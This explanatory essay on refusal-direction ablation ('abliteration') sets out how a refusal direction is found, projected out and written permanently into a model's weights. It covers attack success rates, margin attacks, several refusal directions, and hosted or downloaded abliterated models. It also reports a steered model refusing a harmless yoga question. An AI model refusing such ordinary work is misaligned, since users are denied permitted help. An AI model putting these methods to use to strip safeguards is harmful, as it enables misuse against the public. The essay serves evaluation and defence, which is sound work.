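# Is removing a model's own safety features a realistic threat model?

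## Safety features, attackers and the question

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced refusal in 13 openly available models to one feature of each model's internal state. When they deleted the feature while a model was running, an operation they call directional ablation, the model largely stopped refusing.

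Evaluators now use edits of this kind as a test. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the safety training of 21 models held up under nine kinds of tampering. However, many people who try to misuse a chat model can only type prompts, and it is an open question how much a test on the model's internals reveals about them.

### How a chat model computes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes the lists through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between tokens, so the list for "bank" can reflect that "river" came earlier. A small neural network called an MLP then works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability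 for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for a given token at a given layer.

Neither component overwrites the list. Both add to it:

activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives much the same sum but calls it schematic, because real layers also rescale the numbers and vary in design.

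A chat model is a language model used with software that puts the user's message into a template. Markers in the template show where the message ends and the reply begins. Arditi and colleagues took their measurements at the template tokens that follow the request, to see how the model forms its response.

### Features as directions

An activation may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and no single number has to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model would behave identically if someone rotated the whole residual stream and rotated the weights that read from or write to it to match. Researchers therefore look for directions instead of individual coordinates. A direction is a fixed mixture of coordinates, much as north-east is a fixed mixture of north and east. The dot product of the activation with a vector of length one in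 that direction measures how far the activation lies along it. If that number rises and falls with something recognisable in the text, such as its language or sentiment, researchers call the direction a feature.

The idea that models represent concepts this way is widely held, but it is still a hypothesis. Even if it is true, a direction can track a concept closely without affecting what the model writes. To show that a direction has an effect, a researcher has to change the activation along it and observe a change in behaviour. Harmful and harmless requests must differ on average along the refusal direction, and the direction must also help cause refusal.

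A safety feature in this sense is part of the model itself, but it is easily confused with the filters that companies place around their models. For example, Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a guide for software developers, describes safety classifiers that can decline a request to Claude Fable 5.1. Deleting a direction from a model's activations does not switch off a separate filter. But someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine has no filter to get past unless they install one.

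### Where refusals come from

A model trained only to predict text does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers teach it to refuse through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two common versions of preference training.

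Alignment methods vary a good deal between models. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals), lists the methods used for ten models from 2023 to 2025. Llama 3 8B had cleaned pretraining data, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had RLHF and guardrails. The survey lists only a system prompt (standing instructions the operator places before the conversation) for one Mistral model. The developers of two of the ten models disclosed nothing about their methods.

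Supervised and preference training are usually based on the model's replies, not the computation that produces them. Training adjusts the weights until the model refuses where the developer wants it to, but the developer doesn't specify the internal mechanism. This doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge behind a refused answer. If that knowledge remains, an attacker only has to undo the refusal, which is much easier than teaching the model chemistry. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) cites more than a dozen studies in which a little extra fine-tuning restored capabilities that earlier training had suppressed.

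### Four levels of access

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, what access they have and how much effort they can spend. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) gives an example. The attacker wants a reply with harmful, dangerous or policy-violating content. They can send any text, read the reply and try again, but they cannot see the weights, the activations or the system prompt. The defender may filter what goes in and what comes out, or change the system prompt, without retraining the model.

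That attacker can only send prompts. Consumer chat apps and ordinary paid interfaces for programmers (APIs) both give this access. An attack that changes only the text given to the model is called an input-space attack. Attackers at this level vary a lot in effort. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the user who sends prompts separately from the adversary who submits many queries and uses the responses to refine the attack.

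Some APIs also let the caller write the opening words of the reply, which the model then continues. Programmers call this prefill and use it for harmless purposes, such as keeping a model to one language. Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases* documents the feature for Mistral's API. Prefill interests attackers because a refusal usually appears in the first few words. Anthropic supports prefill on some models and returns an error on others, including Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, according to its migration guide. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and change, can prefill whatever they like. Prefill is also an input-space attack, because it only adds text. Xu and colleagues nevertheless exclude it from their threat model, along with fine-tuning, because they want to study jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behaviour.

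With a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads training examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on its own machines, and the customer sends prompts to the result. The customer changes the weights without seeing them. The provider can end this access for business reasons. A customer's forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes an OpenAI email that allows existing active customers to run new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

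Surveys disagree about how to classify malicious fine-tuning. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, groups it with the attacks that need direct access to a model's internals. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* puts fine-tuning attackers in a separate category. This is more useful for the question of ablation, because a customer of a fine-tuning service chooses the data but cannot control which activations change as a result.

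Full access, which security researchers call white-box access, covers the weights, the activations, the gradients (which measure how a small change in a number inside the model would alter its output) and the ability to fine-tune at will. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has it. Some of a closed model's developers have it too, as would a thief who copied the weights. Outside auditors may get something close. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes a "de facto white-box" arrangement, where an auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

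An attacker with full access to a model can use latent-space attacks, which change the activations directly. These include ablation and steering, which adds or subtracts a chosen vector from the activations. The broader term "model tampering attack" covers any change to activations or weights, including fine-tuning through a service.

How much access an attacker has depends on the deployment as much as on the model. If a company hosts an open-weight model behind a chat window, visitors can only send it prompts, but anyone who downloads the same model has full access to it, including its weights.

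### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given attack. Write S = 1 for a request that the model fulfils and S = 0 for one that it does not. Over n requests:

ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

The ASR depends on several choices that the formula doesn't show. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported an ASR of 89% for its own jailbreak on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival method. The 89% was based on the highest-scoring of 392 replies to each request, while the 31% was based on a single reply. Retrying that many times can greatly raise the ASR by itself. A request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

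Somebody also has to decide which replies count as harmful. Usually this judge is another model, and its mistakes feed into the result:

expected ASR = (true positive rate × true success rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true success rate))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on half of all requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge makes different kinds of errors on each system, so the average measured attack success rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. The requests can also be faulty. Of ten supposedly forbidden political requests in one published set, the team found only one where complying would clearly break the provider's policy.

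This matters when someone compares an attack success rate under ablation with one under prompting. Arditi and colleagues generate one reply per request from the edited model, whereas a prompt attacker may have hundreds of tries. Unless the requests, the judge and the number of attempts match, the difference between the two rates reflects effort and measurement error as well as access. Chouldechova and colleagues restrict their framework to prompting and note that attacks through weights or fine-tuning need a different setup.

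### Worst case and plausible case

An ASR describes one attack. Judging a model against many attackers takes a rule for combining them. Worst-case robustness is how the model fares against the most damaging attack in a stated set A. With S(a, r) = 1 when attack a succeeds on request r:

worst-case robustness = 1 − average over requests r of [maximum over attacks a in A of S(a, r)]

Plausible-case robustness is how the model fares against the attacks that expected attackers are likely to use. Each attack gets a weight w(a) for its likelihood, and the weights add up to 1:

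plausible-case robustness = 1 − sum over attacks a in A of [w(a) × ASR(a)]

The first formula follows Tramèr and Boneh (2019). *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* studied image classifiers under several kinds of distortion. Tramèr and Boneh also defined a plain average, which is the second formula with equal weights. They considered the maximum more natural for security, since a real adversary picks whatever works on each input. The maximum is taken separately for each request, which matters when different attacks succeed on different requests. Suppose one attack succeeds on half of the requests and another succeeds on the other half. Each has an ASR of 50%, but an attacker who can switch between them succeeds on every request, so worst-case robustness is zero.

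For the same set of attacks, worst-case robustness can never be higher than plausible-case robustness, and it can be much lower. Suppose 5% of attackers use ablation, which succeeds on 90% of requests, and the other 95% use a prompt attack that succeeds on 10%. Plausible-case robustness is then 86%, and worst-case robustness is at most 10%.

The worst-case number depends on the set A, which the evaluator has to choose, and an attacker may use an attack outside it. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for a simple classifier, combining small pixel noise with a slight rotation or shift does more damage than letting the attacker choose one or the other. The plausible-case number depends on the weights, which the evaluator has to set by estimating who attacks a given deployment and how.

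### Three separate questions

Asking whether ablation is a "realistic" threat runs together three questions that evidence has to answer separately.

One question is whether an attacker can remove the model's safety features. That depends on who holds the weights, how much skill and computing power the edit takes, and whether the edited model is still worth using.

Another question is whether an attacker with less access could produce the same internal state, or only the same behaviour, a harmful answer. A state is prompt-reachable if some text prompt produces it in the unmodified model. A prompt might draw out the harmful answer while the refusal direction stays fully active, so an attacker might get the behaviour without the state. A state might also be prompt-reachable in principle even if no attacker could ever find the prompt.

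The remaining question is whether models that fail when their safety features are removed also tend to fail under other attacks. Answering it requires scores for many models under both kinds of attack, and the scores could correlate even if the attacks work through different mechanisms. The safety-factor argument, which compares tampering tests to loading a bridge beyond its expected traffic, concerns this question.

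Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other two. The test might correctly rank a model against its competitors for resistance to prompts even if only the developer's own staff could ablate the model. If anyone with a laptop could ablate it, that would matter to whoever decides whether to release the weights, even if the test result predicted nothing about resistance to prompts.

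## How removing a refusal direction works

To find the feature behind refusal, Arditi and colleagues compared how each model processed 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. The harmful requests came from public collections that researchers use to test refusals, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The method doesn't require examples of harmful answers or further training of the model.

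### Finding the direction

Take one layer and one token position. Let μ be the model's average activation there over the harmful requests, and ν its average over the harmless ones. The difference-in-means vector is:

r = μ − ν

Subtracting the means removes most of what the two sets share. Both consist of English instructions in the same chat template, so those properties contribute about equally to μ and ν. The vector r points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one, and its length ‖r‖ is the distance between them. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ = r / ‖r‖, which keeps only the direction.

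Arditi and colleagues calculated r at every layer and every template token after the request. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which makes 160 candidates. They tested each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They kept a candidate only if adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and deleting it left the model's output on harmless requests almost unchanged. They also ruled out the last fifth of the layers, because a direction that close to the output might only represent a word such as "I", which begins many refusals. They chose the remaining candidate whose deletion reduced refusal the most. It came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

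The refusal direction is named for its effect, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent something else, such as "harm" or "danger". They also found that in four base models, which have had no chat or safety training, harmful requests produced activations that pointed much more strongly along the chat model's refusal direction than harmless requests did. Safety training may therefore have linked refusal to a direction that the model already had.

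### Projecting it out

Directional ablation deletes the part of an activation x that lies along r̂:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term r̂ᵀx is the dot product of the two vectors, and multiplying r̂ by it gives the part of x to subtract. In two dimensions, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1):

r̂ᵀx = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new activation has no component along r̂, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. The part of x perpendicular to r̂ is unchanged.

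Arditi and colleagues remove the refusal direction at every token position and in every layer, both before and after the layer's attention output is added to the residual stream. If a later component writes the direction back into the stream, the next ablation removes it again.

They also ran the opposite test, adding the refusal direction r at a single layer while the models processed harmless requests, and the models refused them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous. The two tests show that the direction helps cause refusal.

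### Making the edit permanent

The ablation described so far needs software that intervenes while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that a one-time change to the weights, which they call weight orthogonalisation, has the same effect. Abliteration is usually done this way.

Each component that writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix W, which converts the component's internal result t into the output Wt. The edit removes the r̂ part from every column of that matrix:

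W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The edited component can then add anything to the stream except movement along r̂. The edit applies to the table that supplies each token's first activation, the output matrices of attention and the MLPs, and any constant terms these components add.

The equivalence holds because the residual stream is a running sum. After the edit, the stream starts with no component along r̂ and every layer adds a vector with none, so the sum has none either. Suppose the stream is at (0.8, −0.6) and an unedited layer is about to add (1, 0.5), which has a component of 1 along r̂. Ablation lets the layer add this vector, giving (1.8, −0.1), and then subtracts the part along r̂, (0.6, 0.8), to reach (1.2, −0.9). The edited layer adds only (0.4, −0.3), which also gives (1.2, −0.9). The edit produces an ordinary model file that needs no special code to run.

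### Zeroing or resetting

Ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero, but zero may not be a normal value for the model. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found in early small-scale experiments that zeroing the component significantly degraded performance. In their plot for Llama-3 8B, the components for harmless requests did not centre near zero. Zeroing can therefore push the model into an unfamiliar state, and may not stop the refusal.

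Their remedy was to restore the harmless average after the subtraction:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) + c r̂

Here c is the average of r̂ᵀx over harmless requests. If c is 0.5, the earlier example becomes (0.8, −0.6) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, −0.2). The harmful request now has the same component along r̂ as a typical harmless one.

Yu and colleagues suggest that Arditi's team saw no such damage because harmless requests centre closer to zero in Gemma 2B, one of the models that team used. This can't be the whole explanation, because Arditi's team also zeroed the direction in Llama-3 8B, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 65.8% to 65.0%. It might also matter that Yu and colleagues calculate a separate direction for each layer, whereas Arditi's team uses one direction throughout the model.

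### How often the edited models complied

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. On 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, Llama-3 8B used a stock refusal phrase in 95% of its replies before ablation and 1% after. A separate classifier rated 97% of the replies safe before ablation and 15% after.

The two measures can give different results. When someone asked the edited Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round. That reply contains no refusal phrase, but it is not harmful either. The edited Qwen 72B, by contrast, sometimes opened with a refusal and then answered the request anyway.

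For a comparison with other attacks, the team used 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own classifier for harmful replies. One of the rival attacks was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens to append to a request. The search needs full access to a model, but the resulting attack changes only the text. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

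| Model | No attack | GCG, tailored to each request | Ablation, default system prompt | Ablation, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 28.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 36.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | not tested | 78.0 | 79.2 |

After ablation, Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of the requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% and 74.8%, respectively. HarmBench's rules call for the default system prompt, which suits an attacker who talks to a hosted model and cannot remove the operator's instructions. But anyone who can edit the weights also controls the whole input, as Arditi and colleagues point out, and can leave out the system prompt. The 22.6% figure might apply to a saboteur who edits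 a model that somebody else then deploys with the system prompt, but it does not apply to a person running a downloaded model at home. Reporting only this figure would make Llama-2 7B look far more resistant to that person than it is.

The wording of the system prompt does not fully explain the gap. Llama 2's default prompt has explicit safety instructions and Qwen's has none, but giving Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen 7B reduced its success rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Arditi and colleagues then ran both edited 7B models with 12 different system prompts. Llama 2's success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen's averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9. They suspect that Llama 2 is generally more responsive to system-level instructions. An edited Llama 2 will often still refuse if its system prompt includes safety instructions.

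The table is also evidence against treating ablation as an upper limit on what prompts can do. With the default system prompt, GCG beat ablation on all three Llama 2 models. However, GCG had the advantage of using a new string for each request, while ablation uses a single edit for all requests.

### What the edit costs

An attacker gains little from a model that answers everything badly, so Arditi and colleagues ran the original and edited models on six standard tests. Apart from TruthfulQA, scores fell by less than one percentage point on average, and most differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose GSM8K score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

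After the edit, all 13 models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, where safety training affects the answer. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise. The edited model said there was no definitive proof but then suggested reasons for a cover-up.

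Part of this damage comes from the way Arditi and colleagues found the direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for a direction that would stop refusals without changing answers to harmless requests. On average, TruthfulQA accuracy fell about 40% less when they ablated this direction than when they ablated the difference-in-means direction. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 70.8% unedited, 63.3% with the difference-in-means direction ablated and 67.9% with theirs ablated.

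These tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning on short questions. Arditi and colleagues used several measures of coherence because they consider each one flawed. The scores make it unlikely that ablation severely damages a model, but they do not show how well an edited model would carry out a long harmful task.

### Removal by construction

Arditi and colleagues tested candidate directions by deleting them, then chose the one whose deletion best stopped the model from refusing. It is therefore unsurprising that deleting the chosen direction has this effect.

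The team tested the chosen direction on requests that they had not used to choose it. One small edit worked on these new requests and left most other abilities intact, neither of which was guaranteed. But any model that refuses must compute the refusal somehow, so some change to its internals will always prevent it. A high success rate under ablation shows how concentrated and removable the refusal mechanism is. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether anything other than a deliberate edit would switch it off.

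Later methods make this selection even more explicit. Wollschläger and colleagues trained their direction so that ablating it produces harmful answers. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, broke the computation of a model's MLPs into a large dictionary of features, most of them inactive on any given prompt. They shortlisted 50 features in each of five models and set them to zero one at a time. They called a feature "causally validated" if zeroing it turned at least some refusals into compliance. The most effective feature did this for 82.5% of the refusals they tested it on.

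### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues found that a model can have several directions, each of which disables refusal when deleted. The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper refers to "a single direction", but they describe their work as an existence proof, and their experiments do not show that only one exists.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for what they call concept cones. A cone contains every mixture, with no negative amounts, of a few directions at right angles to each other. For example, if the directions are north and east, the cone contains both and every bearing between them. In a refusal cone, each mixture has to work as a refusal direction by itself. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, though success rates fell as they added dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones,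 perhaps because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14B model, against 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

Two directions at right angles may still belong to one mechanism, because ablating one early in the model can change what later layers write along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect, so they set a stricter condition called representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly met this condition and still stopped refusals when ablated, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together succeeded more often than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this gain.

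This evidence is limited because the team trained all its directions towards the same target replies, which it had produced using the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of reply. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) uses a separate method that replaces the single average of the harmful requests with several representative points, each of which gives its own direction. With only one point, the method reduces to the usual average.

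Some parts of the refusal mechanism only become active after others are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described such self-repair in language models generally. When researchers disabled one attention layer, a later layer increased its contribution and partly compensated. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues found the same pattern in refusal in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once, to search for sets of features whose removal stopped refusals. The search produced 110 features for Llama-3.1 8B and 2,538 for Gemma 2 2B.

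Many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the requests where their removal seemed to matter. Ablating the full sets made Llama comply with 70% of 861 harmful requests and Gemma with 33%. When Prakash and colleagues ablated only the active features, compliance fell to 43% (372 requests) for Llama and 12% (103 requests) for Gemma. The inactive features probably switched on once the active ones were removed, and restored the refusal. Ablating equal numbers of random active features almost never made the models comply, so general damage does not explain the effect. Still, the study covers two fairly small models, and sparse autoencoders trained from different starting points can find quite different features.

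When a model has backup refusal mechanisms, an evaluator who ablates only one direction can underestimate what full access makes possible. The model might keep refusing because the test missed a second direction, and a more patient attacker could remove both.

### Stopping at the boundary

Ablation also leaves room for a stronger attack along a single direction. *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2026) compares refusal to the decision of a linear probe, a classifier that takes the dot product of an activation with a fixed direction and compares it with a threshold. The threshold separates activations for requests the model refuses from activations for requests it answers. Ablation sets the dot product to zero. If the threshold is also zero, ablation moves the activation onto the boundary between refusing and complying, but not past it.

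An attacker can continue past the boundary by some margin m:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) − m r̂

In the two-dimensional example, a margin of 1 moves the activation from (0.8, −0.6) to (0.2, −1.4), where its component along r̂ is −1. Piras and colleagues optimised the margin and achieved higher success rates than existing ablation methods across 15 models, including reasoning models and models that also process images. The project page for *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* shows that ordinary ablation can fail because the activations hover near the boundary during the first few tokens of the reply and sometimes drift back to the refusing side. Activations that started well past the boundary stayed there, even when the team calculated the shift only once, at the end of the request, and reused it for every later token.

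Whether ablation moves an activation onto the boundary depends on the probe's threshold. Yu and colleagues report that harmless requests do not centre near zero in Llama-3 8B, so a threshold halfway between the harmful and harmless averages could put the boundary somewhere other than zero. That would change how far ablation moves an activation relative to the boundary, but the higher success rates would still show that an edit stronger than ablation exists.

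Arditi and colleagues also tried subtracting the whole of r at one layer instead of zeroing the component along r. Subtraction stopped refusals about as well as ablation, but because harmless requests had only a small component along r, it pushed their activations far outside the normal range. In Llama-3 8B, the average prediction error on the model's own replies to harmless requests rose from 0.195 to 0.441 under subtraction, compared with 0.213 under ablation. This may not matter to an attacker who only wants answers to harmful requests.

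Yu and colleagues argued that ablation approximates the worst possible change to a model's activations. They ranked the refusal direction against 99 random directions of the same length and found that it was close to the most damaging. But a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions usually has very little to do with refusal, so this comparison is weak evidence. Pushing past the boundary works better than ablation, and so does deleting several independent directions in Gemma 2 2B. Withstanding ablation therefore does not show that a model is robust to the worst latent-space attacks. Researchers who want to test for that can search for the most damaging perturbation directly.

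## Attackers who can edit the model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can ablate it, and thousands of edited models are already online. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July 2026. Puresource News, summarising a report by the broadcaster NPR, said that NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, had found over 6,000 abliterated models there, up from about 600 in 2024. Both figures count uploads, and one edited model may be uploaded in several file formats. Uploaders also choose their own tags, and neither figure measures how many people use the models or for what.

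Heretic is a tool that automates abliteration. It needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes, according to the NPR report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026). Very large models take more work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) studied one for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. The team's edit took about 2,200 hours of processor time, or $4,400, according to Vonk (2026) in *Open weights, no brakes*. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the edited one refused 2% to 12% and did no worse on science questions. The team estimated that people who had done this before would need only about $1,200.

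Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether an abliterated model breaks this rule, because a model can have its refusals removed without being designed for attacks. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, and Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had treated the two differently.

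### Paying someone else to make the edit

A user can get access to an edited model without downloading it. Wright's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup that began selling access to an edited GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, by its own account, held back the weights for two more weeks to finish safety work. The startup runs the edited model itself and does not offer its weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026).

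Abliteration's customers have only prompt access, but the model they prompt has already lost most of its refusals. An attacker with no technical skill can therefore benefit from ablation that somebody else has done. A hosted service can still filter requests or close an account, but nobody can impose those controls on a copy on a private machine. Abliteration told Wright that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

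The company argues that security teams need to reproduce attacks to defend against them. In SC Media's *abliteration ai launches service for uncensored ai models*, a co-founder said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible". Defenders do run into refusals. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, after an attacker got into its systems in July 2026 and a commercial model refused to help. That is a good argument for letting defenders run their own models, but a weaker one for selling a model without refusals to anyone who pays.

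Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a grey market in "effectively jail-broken" models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation". Wright found no federal policy that requires developers to include specific safeguards, and the government's voluntary pre-release checks exempt open-source models.

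### What a closed model's customer cannot do

The customer of a closed model cannot ablate it, however skilled they are, even if the provider sells fine-tuning. Fasano and colleagues tried three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals, 50 times each, in a simulated setting. Vonk set out which of them a customer of Anthropic's Claude could use:

| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Open to a Claude API customer? |
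|---|---|---|
| Claiming that the task is an authorised security exercise | 64% | Yes, but Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | No, the API does not allow it |
| Abliteration | 100% | No, the weights are not available |

Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Only the first row compares how the two models respond to the same attack. In the other two rows, Claude's advantage is that Anthropic controls what its customers can access, and that advantage would disappear if the weights leaked. Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor.

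### Theft, insiders and hardware faults

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could ablate its safety features, as with any open model. But they would gain only the capabilities that open models lack. In an analysis quoted by Import AI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models lagged closed models by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, and by somewhat more on long tasks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

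A criminal who wants phishing emails has little reason to steal weights for a lead of that size, although a government's hackers might. A thief would also need hardware to run the model and a way to move very large files unnoticed. The weights of Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, take up more than 1.1 terabytes. So theft is probably much rarer than downloading an open model. Publicly known cases would be a poor guide to how rare it is, because victims may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it.

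Insiders face fewer obstacles because some of a developer's staff can already edit the weights and may have a version that refuses less. OpenAI's models caused the July incident at Hugging Face. According to ThreatDown, OpenAI was running them with reduced cyber refusals for an internal test, and they included a model more capable than any it had released. The case shows that a developer may run a model with weakened refusals in the ordinary course of its work. It is not evidence of how often staff abuse their access to models, since no employee was attacking anyone.

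Attackers are least likely to use hardware faults. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) stopped small models from refusing by disturbing the chips they ran on. This attack requires physical access to the device and matters only where the weights are locked to it.

### What the attacker gains

Ablation unlocks what a model already knows but adds no skill, so an attacker's chance of getting a working result has two parts:

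chance of a working result = chance that the model complies × chance that it succeeds once it complies

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) for a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. If an attacker's cover story works 64% of the time, each attempt has about an 8% chance of success (0.64 × 0.12). With abliteration, the chance is 12%. This is only a rough illustration, because the team measured compliance and skill on different tasks, but removing every refusal could not raise the figure above 12%.

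The same edit can give an attacker almost no benefit on an older model. On a second test, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on none. Ablating GLM-5.2 would probably have produced a model that tried every task and failed. Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Early research has found that filtering material about biological weapons out of the training data makes harmful answers less frequent, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

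A recent model may still contain a great deal of knowledge. One of Anthropic's researchers left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher presumably knew what to ask for and how to recognise success, and a novice with the same model might not.

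### Refusals by subject

An overall refusal rate can hide what an edit has done. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (July 2026), Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin tried to remove refusals about cybersecurity while keeping the rest. They work for Cracken AI, which wants such a model for authorised attacks on clients' systems.

They used the difference-in-means method, but chose only requests about hacking for both the harmful and the harmless set. The harmful requests asked for an attack, while the harmless ones covered the same techniques for teaching or defence. Subtracting the averages should then cancel out the subject of hacking and leave the offensive intent. When they used a general set of harmful requests instead, the models no longer refused requests on any subject.

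The method worked best on Kimi K2. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model refused before and after the edit, on the team's own test and on a set of 360 requests from three public benchmarks:

| Test | Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own | Cybersecurity | 100 | 7 |
| Team's own | Privacy violation | 100 | 44 |
| Team's own | Illegal goods | 100 | 56 |
| Team's own | Violence | 100 | 75 |
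| Team's own | Misinformation | 100 | 88 |
| Team's own | Explicit content | 100 | 100 |
| Public benchmarks | Cybercrime | 88 | 51 |
| Public benchmarks | Misinformation | 98 | 74 |
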